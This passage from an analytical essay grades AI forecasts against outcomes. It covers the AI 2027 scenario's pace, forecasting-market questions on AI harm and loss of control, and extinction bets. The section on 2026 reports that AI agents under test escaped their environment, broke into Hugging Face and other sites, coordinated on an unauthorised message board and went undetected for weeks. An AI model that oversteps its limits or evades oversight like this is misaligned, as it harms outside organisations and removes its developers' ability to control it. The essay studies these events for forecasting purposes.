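OpenAI's valuation, for example, was $300 billion when AI 2027 came out in April 2025. The scenario's leading company reached $500 billion in June, and OpenAI reached it by October. Two months of predicted growth therefore took about six, or roughly 0.33 times the predicted pace. The authors calculated 0.44, presumably because they used slightly different dates or measured growth over a longer period. On SWE-bench Verified, the scenario predicted a rise of 13 points, from 72% to 85%. The actual rise was 2.5 points, about 0.19 of the predicted gain.

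The authors averaged the results within categories such as computing power, and then across categories. Depending on the type of average, this gave 58–66% of the scenario's pace, and they settled on about 65%. Weighting all 15 predictions equally would have given a mean of 75% or a median of 84%. They rejected this because seven of the 15 concerned computing power, which they consider less informative than what AI can do. Their argument is reasonable, but the choice has a large effect on the dates. The scenario's takeoff begins in January 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, it would begin after 32 months, in late 2027. At 84% it would begin in about May 2027, and at 58% in about April 2028.

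The grade for METR's time horizon depends on which prediction one uses. Progress at the 80% success rate was 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the authors' April 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as on the graph they had published, which contained an error. Someone who had seen only the graph could fairly call the prediction a miss. For the end of 2026, the old model gives a time horizon of about three working weeks, and a newer one gives about a year. A reader of the AI Futures Project's post asked which of the two was the prediction.

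### The weaknesses of self-grading

In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put the pace at about 75%, with a range of 70–90% depending on the metrics and the method of averaging. But the AI Futures Project had also changed the list of metrics. It dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, which included the poor result on SWE-bench Verified, and the late-2025 predictions about computing power, most of which had been on pace. It makes sense to retire predictions whose dates have passed, but because the list changed, the rise from 65% to 75% doesn't measure an acceleration.

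The largest error in August concerned how much the public notices AI. The survey the authors had chosen showed no increase, and they wondered whether they should have picked a better measure, since AI seemed much more prominent than a year earlier. They may well be right, but people rarely question a measure that has confirmed their prediction, so it helps to have somebody else do the grading.

The qualitative grades leave even more room for judgment. The authors counted the scenario's bioweapons claim as on track because OpenAI and Anthropic had moved their models into higher risk categories. A reader objected that both companies had done so as a precaution, and that there was much less evidence that models help novices with laboratory work. The novice trial described above supports that objection. The authors were harder on themselves about the leading company's advantage. The scenario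 put OpenBrain 3–9 months ahead of its rivals, and they estimated the real lead at 0–2 months.

The 65% pace is also not a Brier or logarithmic score. AI 2027 gave no probabilities for its individual predictions, so nobody can calculate how much each miss should count against it. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyzes a survey that allows a rough comparison with other forecasters. The respondents expected 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, when the actual score was 81%, and they underestimated the AI companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two. AI 2027 also overestimated the benchmark score and underestimated revenue.

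### The dispute over uplift

The newsletter Second Thoughts argued that the most important failure was in "uplift", the extent to which AI speeds up its own development, and that this was hidden in the 65% figure. The whole scenario depends on uplift, and the authors had graded progress on it at only 17% of the predicted pace.

Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that the figure was misleadingly low because they had overestimated how much AI was helping in early 2025, before METR published a trial in which AI tools slowed programmers down. As an invented example, suppose they had predicted a rise from 1.2 times normal speed to 1.5, but the real rise was from 1.05 to 1.25. Measuring from their mistaken estimate of 1.2 gives a rise of 0.05, or 17% of the predicted 0.30, while measuring from the true starting point of 1.05 gives a rise of 0.20, or two-thirds of the prediction.

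This is a good defence of the authors' sense of the trend, but they were still wrong about how useful AI was at the time of writing. *Second Thoughts* corrected its article. Lifland also pointed out that the article's 80% figure for revenue was an average of revenue and valuation. Valuation was at 44%, so revenue alone must have been at about 116%.

### What the authors themselves expected

The scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when the team started writing, but his median had moved to 2028 by publication. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030, whereas the scenario has one in March 2027. So neither of them thought events would probably move as fast as the scenario describes.

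The February grade of 65% was roughly the pace that Kokotajlo's own median implied. If takeoff began in January 2028 instead of January 2027, the pace would be 21 months divided by 33, or 64%. Lifland's median implied a pace of 40% at most, so progress in 2025 was faster than he had expected. Even so, both men's timelines lengthened during 2025.

The table follows their medians. The milestones differ, so only neighbouring rows with the same milestone are directly comparable.

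| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion (Kokotajlo), superhuman coder (Lifland) | 2028 | 2030 |
| Around January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

An "automated coder" exists when a leading AI company would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives several reasons for the shift in April. After METR revised its test and added new models, Kokotajlo thought that time horizons were doubling every 4 months and Lifland thought every 4.5 months. Both had previously assumed 5.5. Revenue from coding agents had also grown quickly. Finally, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 impressed Kokotajlo so much that he cut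 the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. With time horizons doubling every four months, that change alone moves his forecast about six months earlier.

A method added in August is based on how much AI speeds up coding. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that AI was then doubling programmers' speed, that an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speedup, and that the speedup minus one doubled every five months. (The method subtracts one because a speedup of 1 means that AI isn't helping.) Going from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the automated coder around May 2028. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, the date would be late 2027.

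Two other methods, based on time horizons and on revenue, gave similar dates. Kokotajlo took this agreement as a reason to be somewhat more confident. The agreement was weak evidence, because the same few people chose the inputs for all three methods and acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

### The November reversal

Less than three months later, the authors thought those forecasts were much too slow. On 5 November 2026, METR published a report by four researchers who had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. They estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as in the past (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times) and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. That would put reality five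 months ahead of the scenario on the measure that had received a poor grade in February.

In August, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup this large by November. All the authors now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

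Outsiders can't easily check the evidence behind this change. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important data from METR's report. OpenAI published richer data the same month and found only a small increase in its own rate of progress on a similar measure. At the low end of METR's range, AI would provide a speedup of only about 1.2 times. The blogger Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* agreed with the direction of the update but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

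The new forecast will be hard to score. A superhuman AI researcher exists, roughly, when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. No company is likely to face that choice, so someone will have to judge which it would have preferred. The forecast also assumes that nobody substantially slows development. If a company or government does, a missed date wouldn't necessarily show that the forecast was wrong.

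### The rival account

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, published *AI as Normal Technology* in the same month as AI 2027. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to change the economy over decades as people and organizations adapt to it. They didn't write a dated scenario, so nobody can calculate a pace for them. *Second Thoughts* proposed three claims that would have to hold for this view to win:

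- Success on benchmarks and in coding will carry over poorly to broader real-world work.
- Organizations will be slow to adopt AI even where it is useful.
- AI will not become radically superhuman, because the real world often requires trial and error.

The first claim is the easiest to score. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam compares benchmarks with data on how staff at AI companies use their own models. At an 80% success rate, AI could complete real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI (after his adjustments) and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmarks were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively, and the original AI 2027 curve was more than 100 times too high. Naam acknowledges that the AI 2027 team had warned of such a gap, since experts who know a project can work up to ten times faster than the programmers who set METR's task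 lengths. His figures are good evidence against taking time horizons literally, but weaker evidence against rapid progress, because a company could speed up its work a lot by having AI do thousands of short tasks.

People can also measure adoption, but they disagree about what the measurements mean. In their 2026 exchange, *Second Thoughts* called OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue of roughly $60 billion extremely high for such a young technology but extremely low for AI as capable as the benchmarks imply. Lifland thought the revenue trend should far outweigh anecdotes about businesses struggling to use AI. Nobody had specified in advance how much revenue would support either view. The third claim would be proved false if AI became radically superhuman, but it has no deadline after which it would be confirmed.

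The two teams later agreed in a joint essay that AI would remain a normal technology until somebody built "strong AGI", and that it would no longer be one if this happened soon. *Second Thoughts* likewise wrote that the explosive and more gradual views make nearly the same predictions until then. Lifland disagreed. He expected plenty of evidence to favour one view or the other before strong AGI, but worried that people wouldn't change their minds unless the evidence was obvious and conclusive. The dispute over METR's report supports his view so far. AI 2027 implies that the speedup from AI should grow, and the two companies with the best data have published conflicting results.

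### Speed and danger

Most of the measured claims are only about speed. Revenue, valuations and benchmark scores could all rise on schedule whether or not AI escaped human control. Uplift is more relevant to danger, since faster research would leave people less time to notice and fix a problem. But the scenario's two endings share the same history until they split in 2027, and every prediction graded so far comes before the split. Perfect grades would therefore be equally likely under both endings (a likelihood ratio of 1).

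Some of the predicted events bear on danger, and a failed prediction isn't always reassuring. In the story, OpenBrain secures its systems against criminal gangs and disgruntled employees. The authors judged in August that Anthropic and OpenAI had not reached that level, because they weren't yet secure against their own AI agents, some of which broke into outside organizations in 2026. That makes the real world look more dangerous than the story. China hasn't consolidated its AI projects as it does in the story, which may make the real world look safer, since the fictional companies cut corners partly because they fear losing a race. A measure of the overall pace of progress can't show whether a failed prediction makes the world look more or less dangerous.

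The claims about motives matter most for extinction risk and are the hardest to grade. A reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* on LessWrong noted that it graded capabilities rigorously, but that nobody could grade a claim that a model was aligned until something went badly wrong. The reader hoped that research into the inner workings of models would eventually provide a way to measure alignment. In their November update, Lifland and his co-authors wrote that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher. METR's findings on speed make that warning more urgent, but they don't test whether it is true.

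Paul Christiano, who lost the olympiad bet to Yudkowsky and now sits on OpenAI's board, also responded to METR's report. As Mother Jones reports, he said in a personal capacity that there was "a reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people, or of the government being overthrown. This claim is about danger and has a deadline in May 2027. But he gave no probability in that statement, so if neither event happens by then, nobody can work out how much that should count against him.

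## Questions about AI accidents and the incidents of 2026

Christiano warned of a disaster within six months but gave no probability. Since at least 2023, forecasting platforms have hosted questions about AI-caused harm that have both a deadline and a probability. These cover deaths, financial damage and AI systems that act without permission, whereas the benchmarks and bets above were mostly about what AI can do. The questions can now be compared with real events, because AI companies' own agents broke into outside organizations in 2026.

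### Prices on AI-caused harm

The thresholds vary a lot, as six questions show:

- Metaculus' *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction* requires at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. In January 2025, 135 forecasters put the chance at 75%. Late that year, 141 forecasters put it at 80%.
- A stricter Metaculus question with the same deadline requires at least 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage. The forecast rose from 25% among 36 people in December 2024 to 40% among 41 people in late 2025.
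- Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* requires a single event and counts each death as $10 million. In October 2025 the market, which had 71 traders, gave a 25% chance by the end of 2026 and 71% by the end of 2030.
- Manifold's *Will there be an AI loss of control incident* requires more than $100 million in damage in 2026 from an AI that evades oversight or acts in ways its developers didn't intend. The price was 25% in May 2026, with 26 traders.
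- Manifold's *Major company suffers serious damage from AI agent in 2026?* concerns companies worth over $10 billion and agents that their own staff started. The price was 21% in April 2026, with seven traders.
- On Metaculus, dschwarz and will_aldred (2023), in *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country*, asked whether people would widely attribute such a disaster to an AI cyberattack before 2025. The 84 forecasters gave it 1%, and it resolved no.

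The other five run until the end of 2026 or later. Two other Manifold markets with deadlines before 2025 also resolved no: *Will AI spread through malware before 2025?* and *Will a theft of >$10M of intellectual property be widely attributed* to an AI cyberattack.

The two Metaculus forecasts for 2032 are an odd combination. Any event that satisfies the stricter question, at 40%, also satisfies the looser one, at 80%. The forecasts therefore imply that if an AI malfunction does $1 billion of damage or kills 100 people, there is a 50% chance that a malfunction will also do $200 billion of damage or kill 1,000. A year earlier, they implied a one-in-three chance. Only a few dozen people answered the stricter question, so the rise could be due to a few people changing their forecasts or joining.

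Markets with very few traders are worse. Manifold's *Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage*, a market on how much harm an AI system will do within any three days by 2027, had three traders. They gave a 64% chance to the lowest bracket, which ends at 100 deaths or $100 million, but the market's expected value was 142,000 deaths or $142 billion. Nearly all of that came from the 5% chance they gave the highest bracket, which has no upper limit.

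The questions also differ in what kind of harm counts. The loss-of-control market excludes damage from human misuse and from AI that works as designed. The $1 billion market would count the crash of an aircraft piloted by AI, even if no one had lost control of the AI in a broader sense. Loss of control should matter much more than such a crash to a forecaster who fears an AI takeover, but most of the prices cover both kinds of event.

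Other questions are about disobedience and don't require any damage. The 29 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported to have independently gained unauthorized access* (2024) to another computer system before 2025 gave it a 5% chance, and it resolved no. Manifold's *Will an AI system be reported to have independently gained unauthorized access*, which moved the deadline to 2033, stood at 88% in April 2025, and Metaculus forecasters gave 95% for the same deadline that June. In November 2025, the median date on Metaculus' *When will an AI gain unauthorized access to systems* (2025) outside its designated environment was 20 November 2028, about three years away. Its 16 forecasters gave only a 25% chance that it would happen before 8 April 2027.

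### What happened in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its most advanced public model and a newer, unreleased one on hard cybersecurity problems. The agents left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI and two outside research firms released technical reports on the attack in August (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). One of the firms, METR (2026), took no payment from OpenAI and focused on 7 to 13 July, when the agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board. According to Semafor's *OpenAI hack shows emergent AI risks* (2026), the swarms totalled 1,200 agents and gained control of sensitive systems at both companies. Two later generations of agents continued undetected for weeks.

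Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company replaced the affected credentials, hired forensic specialists and informed law enforcement. Anthropic then checked 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* reports that Anthropic found three incidents, about one per 47,000 runs, in which its Claude models had entered outside organizations' systems without permission. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* lists later attacks by agents on a German wiki, a gym's booking website and an Australian government healthcare site, and says that none of these incidents, including the one at Hugging Face, caused significant damage.

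On an ordinary reading, July's break-in counts as an AI gaining unauthorized access to another computer system. It came 28 months before the median date that forecasters in November 2025 gave for such an event, and nine months before the date by which they gave it a 25% chance of happening.

On questions about harm, forecasters may instead have overestimated AI. In May 2023, Metaculus (2023) asked when someone would first report that an agent built on a language model had been used to do significant real-world harm. The 43 forecasters' median date was 5 May 2024, and they gave only a 4.3% chance to a date after the end of 2026. In June 2025, more than a year after the median date, Metaculus had still not ruled on the question. These crowds are small, but the pattern resembles the novice laboratory trial, where people who had underestimated AI on benchmarks overestimated its effect in practice.

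The Hugging Face break-in easily meets the behavioural condition of the 2026 loss-of-control market, since the agents acted in ways OpenAI hadn't intended and escaped its oversight. But no public estimate puts the damage near the required $100 million. The market on major companies is harder to resolve. OpenAI is large enough to qualify, its own staff started the agents, and METR mentions a later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure. A judge would have to decide whether that compromise amounted to "serious damage" to OpenAI.

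Some criteria don't clearly cover the July incident, in which AI agents under test broke into a real company, Hugging Face. Manifold's *Will an AI system autonomously access restricted high-risk systems or data* counts only deployed systems and excludes laboratory demonstrations. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the US Congress, has a similar gap. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, it would make developers report events such as ten deaths, $100 million in damage or a loss of control, but only if they occur outside "structured testing". The bill's sponsors cite the Hugging Face incident as an example of the danger, but OpenAI could argue that the bill wouldn't have required it to report the incident.

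When a question depends on an incident being reported, a "no" may mean that nothing happened or that a company kept quiet. Fortune (2026) points out that the public knows about the July incident only because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to disclose it. Public records can also mislead the person judging the question. OECD's *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organization's incident monitor, dates the break-in to 22 July, more than a week after the period that METR examined.

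### FRI's criteria against the record

FRI's 22 participants wrote and answered their questions in the spring of 2023, so nobody could have worded them to fit these events. All the questions below have deadlines around 2030, so "unmet" means not yet met as of November 2026.

| Question | Concerned median | Skeptical median | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR finds that AI can replicate, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | Unmet, though parts are arguable |
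| Cyberattacks | 20% | 10% | Unmet |
| Escalating warning shots | 5% | 0.25% | Unmet |
| Power-seeking shutdown | 30% | 5% | Arguable |

Rosenberg and colleagues expected the METR question to narrow the disagreement between the two sides more than any other question. The question is whether METR, or a project with similar aims, will conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can devise effective strategies for copying themselves, acquire resources effectively, and avoid being switched off "in the wild". The abilities must appear in real conditions or in tests that closely simulate them.

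The evidence from July is strongest on gaining resources, since the agents took control of systems at two companies. The evidence on avoiding shutdown is mixed. Later generations went unnoticed for weeks, but going unnoticed is easier than surviving a determined attempt to switch you off. The evidence on self-copying is weakest, because one group of agents can hand its work to the next without a model copying itself to a new machine. The evidence would be stronger if the agents had taken the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. In September 2026, 14 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will it be confirmed before 2027* gave a 7% chance that anyone would confirm this about any OpenAI model.

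The question requires an evaluator to conclude that models have all three abilities, regardless of how one interprets the July events, and no such public finding has turned up. METR's August report covered one week of the agents' activity and left out the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, which is probably more relevant to resources and shutdown than anything else in the episode. METR could still resolve the question as yes after ordinary tests, without another incident.

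"Cyberattacks" is hardly closer to resolution, even though AI agents attacked companies on their own initiative in 2026. None of that year's incidents is known to have injured anyone, so they don't count toward the question's threshold of 100 deaths or injuries, and none did enough damage to rank among the ten most expensive attacks.

"Escalating warning shots" is even further from resolving yes. It requires an AI system to cause an event that kills 10,000 people or does $1 billion of damage within three days, followed within three years by another event that kills 100,000 or does $10 billion of damage. The rules exclude drops in a company's market value, so a stock market panic after a break-in wouldn't count. Harm by a terrorist counts if advanced AI made it possible. The related "Warning shot" question required a single event with more than 10,000 deaths or $10 billion in damage, and that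 hasn't happened either.

"Power-seeking shutdown" is the question closest to the events of 2026. It resolves yes if developers try to disable or destroy one of their own AI systems that cost at least $10 million, after it shows one of several listed behaviours. These include hacking on its own initiative and getting around its developers' attempts to restrain it. The July agents clearly hacked on their own initiative, and arguably also got around their developers' attempts to restrain them.

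It is unclear what counts as disabling "an AI system". If stopping a group of running agents is enough, any company that ends such an attack has met the condition. If the developer must retire the underlying model, the condition is much harder to meet, and one of the models involved was already on sale to the public. FRI gave this question only ten minutes of participants' time and wrote no further rules. If a judge decides on yes, the result would favour the concerned group by 6 to 1, because that group's forecast was 30% and the other group's was 5%. A reader who had trusted both groups equally would then give the concerned group 86% of her trust, at least on questions of this kind.

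### Two events behind the same yes

Even if a judge ruled that "Power-seeking shutdown" had resolved yes, the two groups might disagree about whether anything important had happened. Rosenberg and colleagues credit Alex Lawsen, who commented on their report, with the point that the two sides picture different events when they read the same question. In their example, "Will an AI resist being shut down?", one side may imagine a system that defies powerful governments, while the other imagines a minor fault.

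It is hard to hold anyone to a conditional forecast when a yes can be either grave or technical. The median skeptic gave a 1% chance of existential catastrophe if the METR question resolved yes, and 0.1% if it didn't. Suppose a skeptic with those numbers thought a yes had a 20% chance of being grave and an 80% chance of being technical. She might put catastrophe at 4.6% after a grave yes and 0.1% after a technical one, which averages 1%. If the yes turns out to be technical, she should stay at 0.1%. Her critics could accuse her of breaking her promise to move to 1%, even though staying at 0.1% follows from her original reasoning.

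The participants' comments show that they imagined very different events. A skeptic identified as James in the report noted that models might have the three abilities "only barely", that the question's wording didn't require harm to anyone, and that a yes would lead people to improve their safeguards. One concerned participant added ten percentage points to his estimate because a yes would mean that dangerous AI was coming sooner. Another said she would be slightly less worried because evaluators would have caught the behaviour by 2030.

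Among participants who spent an hour on "Escalating warning shots", the median concerned participant put the chance of catastrophe at 17% if the disasters happened and about 23% if they didn't. The skeptics moved in the opposite direction, with a median of 1.3% if the disasters happened and 0.1% if they didn't. In the ten-minute version, which used the same thresholds, the concerned group's median was 37% if the disasters happened. Medians of eleven people are noisy, but the disagreement makes sense, because two disasters would show that AI was dangerous and might also frighten governments into controlling it. How a person weighs these two effects depends on the disaster and the response she imagines.

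Concerned and skeptical readers can both find support in July's break-in. A concerned reader can point to the agents' coordination. Semafor reports that agents described the "sacrifice" of individual agents as serving the "collective", which sounds like the beginnings of a group with its own purposes. A skeptical reader can answer that the agents were trying to do well on a test that OpenAI had given them. The Institute for Security and Technology quotes a description of the model as "hyperfocused" on that test. On this account, OpenAI didn't limit the task clearly or seal the environment properly, and engineers know how to fix both problems.

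Epoch AI treated the break-in as an accident. It thought the most capable models had so far mostly helped cybersecurity, because companies restricted access to them and defenders were finding and repairing more serious flaws. But it also saw the incident as a sign of what could happen if such models became widely available or acted offensively on their own. Readers of Astral Codex Ten argued over whether better containment was the answer. One compared OpenAI to someone who leaves a lockpicker alone in a locked room and, after he escapes, decides to buy a different brand of lock. The commenter thought better isolation was worthwhile, but that competent people also needed to watch such a system and be ready to stop it.

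I find neither reading absurd, a writer on either side might say, but they do predict different things.

If the main problem was poor containment, incidents should become rarer as companies seal their test environments, even as models improve. If the deeper problem is the models' tendency to ignore boundaries, better models should keep finding new ways out. Forecasters could write a question about the number of break-ins disclosed each year, though that number could also rise because companies check more carefully.

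People on the same side of the debate can also disagree about what counts as a "warning shot". Rob Bensinger, who has worked for MIRI, objected to the rules of a Manifold market about whether a warning shot would come well before an AI disaster that kills at least a billion people. He asked whether an AI would have to blow up an office building to count, and suggested asking about a sudden, dramatic disaster with at least 100 deaths. FRI's "Warning shot" requires more than 10,000 deaths or $10 billion in damage. 80,000 Hours uses the phrase for the incidents of 2026, in which nobody is known to have died. The claim that "we have had a warning shot" could therefore be true by 80,000 Hours' standard and false by the other two.

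Real-money exchanges face the same kind of problem. Astral Codex Ten reports that Kalshi has a staff member with good judgment decide whether an event satisfies the rules, while Polymarket uses a much more complicated process. Either process can decide who gets paid without resolving traders' disagreements about what the event means for AI risk.

### Who changed their mind

No series of prices from before and after July has been found for any of these risk questions, so it isn't clear whether the incidents changed forecasts. Forecasts on the two Metaculus questions for 2032 rose in 2025, before the break-in. The loss-of-control market's 25% price dates from May 2026, and a later price would be hard to interpret because the chance of an event by December should fall as less time remains.

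Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Meta, or Alphabet CEO pledge AI autonomy limits before 2027?* asks whether one of these CEOs will publicly commit to specific limits. On 31 July, 15 days after Hugging Face disclosed the incident, 96 forecasters gave such a pledge a 10% chance. The page listed highly visible incidents as a reason to expect one, but the forecasters evidently didn't think this incident would be enough. Without an earlier forecast, we can't tell whether the probability rose or fell after the incident.

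The draft of the AI Kill Switch Act is dated 13 July, before the public knew about the break-in. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill on 23 July, a week after the disclosure. The incident gave them an example to support the bill, but the bill is poor evidence that the incident changed their views.

Public comments from people worried about AI mostly treat the incidents as confirming their concerns. The Institute for Security and Technology does so in the title of its piece. 80,000 Hours argues that a similar swarm could do far more damage to a bank or hospital, and that loss of control could cause a global catastrophe within one to ten years, but it doesn't say that the July incidents raised its estimate. Semafor's analysts did say that the agents' coordination significantly increases the risk of AI escaping human control.

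Someone who was already certain that such a break-in would happen has little reason to update when it does. People who thought it unlikely should update most, but no named skeptic appears to have published a probability of catastrophe both before and after the incidents. Skeptics may not have bothered because they expected their estimates to change little. In FRI's data, the median skeptic expected to put the chance of catastrophe at 0.20% if "Power-seeking shutdown" resolved yes, compared with 0.12% if it resolved no.

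## Bets and markets on human extinction

Questions about accidents and break-ins are only proxies for human extinction, but some platforms ask about extinction directly. Manifold has hosted a market on whether AI will wipe out humanity before 2030, and Metaculus asks whether humans will go extinct before 2100. These forecasts are hard to interpret because no platform can pay or score anyone for correctly predicting extinction.

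### Why the price of extinction means so little

Suppose a share pays $1 if humanity is extinct in ten years, and a trader thinks the chance is 30%. She might pay up to 30 cents for a share in an ordinary event with the same odds, but this one pays out only when she is dead, so it is worthless to her if she holds it to the end. The opposite share pays $1 in every future in which she could spend the money. If she is saving for that date anyway, her 30% estimate doesn't affect whether she buys either share.

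The price should therefore fall towards zero, but a distant deadline can keep it too high, as with "Cyberattacks". If a safe investment earns 4% a year, even a trader who is certain that humanity will survive has no reason to correct a ten-year price below about 32 cents. Traders can also buy extinction shares in the hope of selling them when other people become more alarmed, and the price then partly reflects guesses about future alarm. On Manifold, which uses play money, some people may buy them just to make a point.

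Scoring rules have a similar problem. If humanity survives, a Metaculus forecaster who believes extinction has a 10% chance earns about 85 points under the Baseline score for entering that forecast, but would earn almost 100 for entering 0.1%, the lowest the site allows. If humanity goes extinct, no one will be left to deduct points for a forecast that was too low. She therefore has an incentive to enter the lowest forecast she can, even though the same rule rewards honesty on other questions.

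### Paying the pessimist first

In January 2017, Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky bet on whether AI outside human control would end the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan (2017) reports that he paid Yudkowsky $100 immediately, since Yudkowsky could not collect any winnings after the world ended. Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by the deadline.

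The terms are easy to judge. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still alive on the surface of the Earth, and neither man can argue that everyone is living in a simulation or that an AI has fooled them into thinking the world survived. But because the terms are so simple, Caplan would also win if AI took over and left a few thousand people alive. He would win, too, if someone deliberately used an AI under their control to end the world.

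To work out what such a bet implies, let *X* be the payment now, *Y* the repayment after inflation, *T* the number of years and *p* the pessimist's probability of doom. Let *r* be the yearly return, after inflation, that would make her indifferent between money now and money later if she were certain to survive. The payment is then worth *X*(1 + *r*)^*T* at the deadline, and she expects to repay (1 − *p*)*Y*. She breaks even when the two are equal:

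*p* = 1 − *X*(1 + *r*)^*T* / *Y*

The table applies this formula to the 2017 bet, which lasts 13 years, and to Caplan's 2026 repeat with Greg Colbourn, an AI safety campaigner. In the repeat, Caplan paid $250 and will receive $500, adjusted for inflation, at the same deadline. The last column treats "less than four years" as four.

| Yearly return *r* | Break-even probability, 2017 bet | Break-even probability, 2026 bet |
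|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% | 46% |
| 5% | 6% | 39% |
| 10% | Below zero | 27% |

Yudkowsky's acceptance of the bet could imply a probability of doom above 50% or only above 6%, depending on how much he values money now relative to money in 2030. This time preference matters less over four years, so the 2026 terms are better evidence of belief.

However, these bets are informative only about the pessimist's beliefs. Suppose Caplan would otherwise invest his $100 until 2030. If the world ends, he loses it whether or not he made the bet, so he only needs to compare what he would have if he survives, which is $200 with the bet or $100 plus investment returns without it. The bet is better if those returns stay below about 5.5% a year. Caplan himself described the wager as mainly a bet that real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates would stay below that level. A saver who thought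 the world was 40% likely to end could have taken his side for the same reason.

The economist Scott Sumner asked in a comment on the announcement how the bet differed from any other loan, since nobody would have to repay a mortgage after the end of the world either. The objection is serious because a pessimist who can borrow from a bank at less than 5.5% after inflation gets better terms there, however certain he is of doom. The price of the bet therefore depends on access to credit as well as on beliefs about extinction.

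Yudkowsky also cautioned that the bet did not necessarily represent a strong view about the odds. In 2016 he had lost two bets worth thousands of dollars, one against AlphaGo winning its match with Lee Sedol and one against Donald Trump winning the presidency, while Caplan kept winning his bets. Yudkowsky joked that he wanted to exploit this pattern by having Caplan bet on the world's survival.

One commenter described an older bet, in which he paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008 and would receive $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone created an unaligned superintelligence and the world survived. Ignoring interest, Yudkowsky breaks even if he gives that outcome a 1% chance. This bet comes closer to testing whether superintelligence would be dangerous, because the commenter collects only if the world survives one. But it has no deadline, and the two sides would have to agree that the AI was both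 superintelligent and unaligned.

### Colbourn's wagers and the risk of default

Colbourn had already made a larger bet. In *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, Vasco Grilo (2024) describes transferring €10,000 to PauseAI, which campaigns to halt advanced AI development. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they must pay Grilo, or an organization he chooses, €20,000 adjusted for inflation. Grilo put the risk of human extinction at about one in ten million per year. Colbourn thought AGI was at most five years away and had about a 90% chance of causing doom.

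Grilo's main worry was that Colbourn would default. He assumed that his money would otherwise earn 5% a year after inflation in shares, and grow by a factor of 1.20 over the life of the bet. The bet would double it if Colbourn paid in full, so Grilo needed to expect at least 60% of the payment, which meant he could accept up to a 40% chance of getting nothing. That is also the pessimist's break-even probability in the formula when *r* is 5%, so an outsider can't tell from the terms whether they reflect concern about extinction or about default.

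A commenter on the Caplan–Yudkowsky bet pointed out that someone who becomes more certain of doom has less reason to save for repayment. A commenter on Grilo's post argued that it would be irrational for a true believer to take such a bet in good faith. Colbourn replied that he thought the world was "maybe 60% doomed", so there were many futures in which he would care about his reputation. Grilo expected the world to look much the same in 2027, so he expected Colbourn to pay.

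Collateral would protect the optimist but could defeat the purpose of the bet. If Colbourn had to lock up €20,000 to receive €10,000, he would have less to spend before the predicted extinction than if he had never bet. A house would work better as security because the owner can keep using it. But one participant in the discussion had heard from someone who consulted a lawyer that such a contract would be unenforceable.

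Another commenter said that Colbourn could do strictly better by borrowing €10,000 and repaying about €15,000 four years later. Colbourn replied that banks wouldn't lend to him without a stable income, and that loans secured against his cryptocurrency cost around 10% a year and might rise above 15%. His main motive was to show how seriously he took the danger, and he thought a given sum for PauseAI in 2024 was worth far more than twice that sum in 2028.

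These motives make it hard to infer his probability from the bet. At one point he gave humanity about a 50% chance of surviving the next five years. If the risk were spread evenly, that would mean a 40% chance of doom by the end of 2027, which is the break-even point at 5%. But he also expected his investments to more than double over the period, which would cover the repayment even if he assigned doom zero probability. Someone who also values the publicity can rationally accept even worse odds.

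In March 2025 Colbourn agreed to a variation with another donor, who gave $5,000 to PauseAI's American branch. Colbourn promised to repay $3,125 in July 2026 and $4,375 in January 2028, adjusted for inflation, with each payment due only if more than a billion people were alive on that date. Because the threshold is higher, the pessimist can win even if many people survive a collapse. With the repayment split, the donor also learns whether Colbourn pays before the larger sum is due.

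### Whether interest rates contain a forecast

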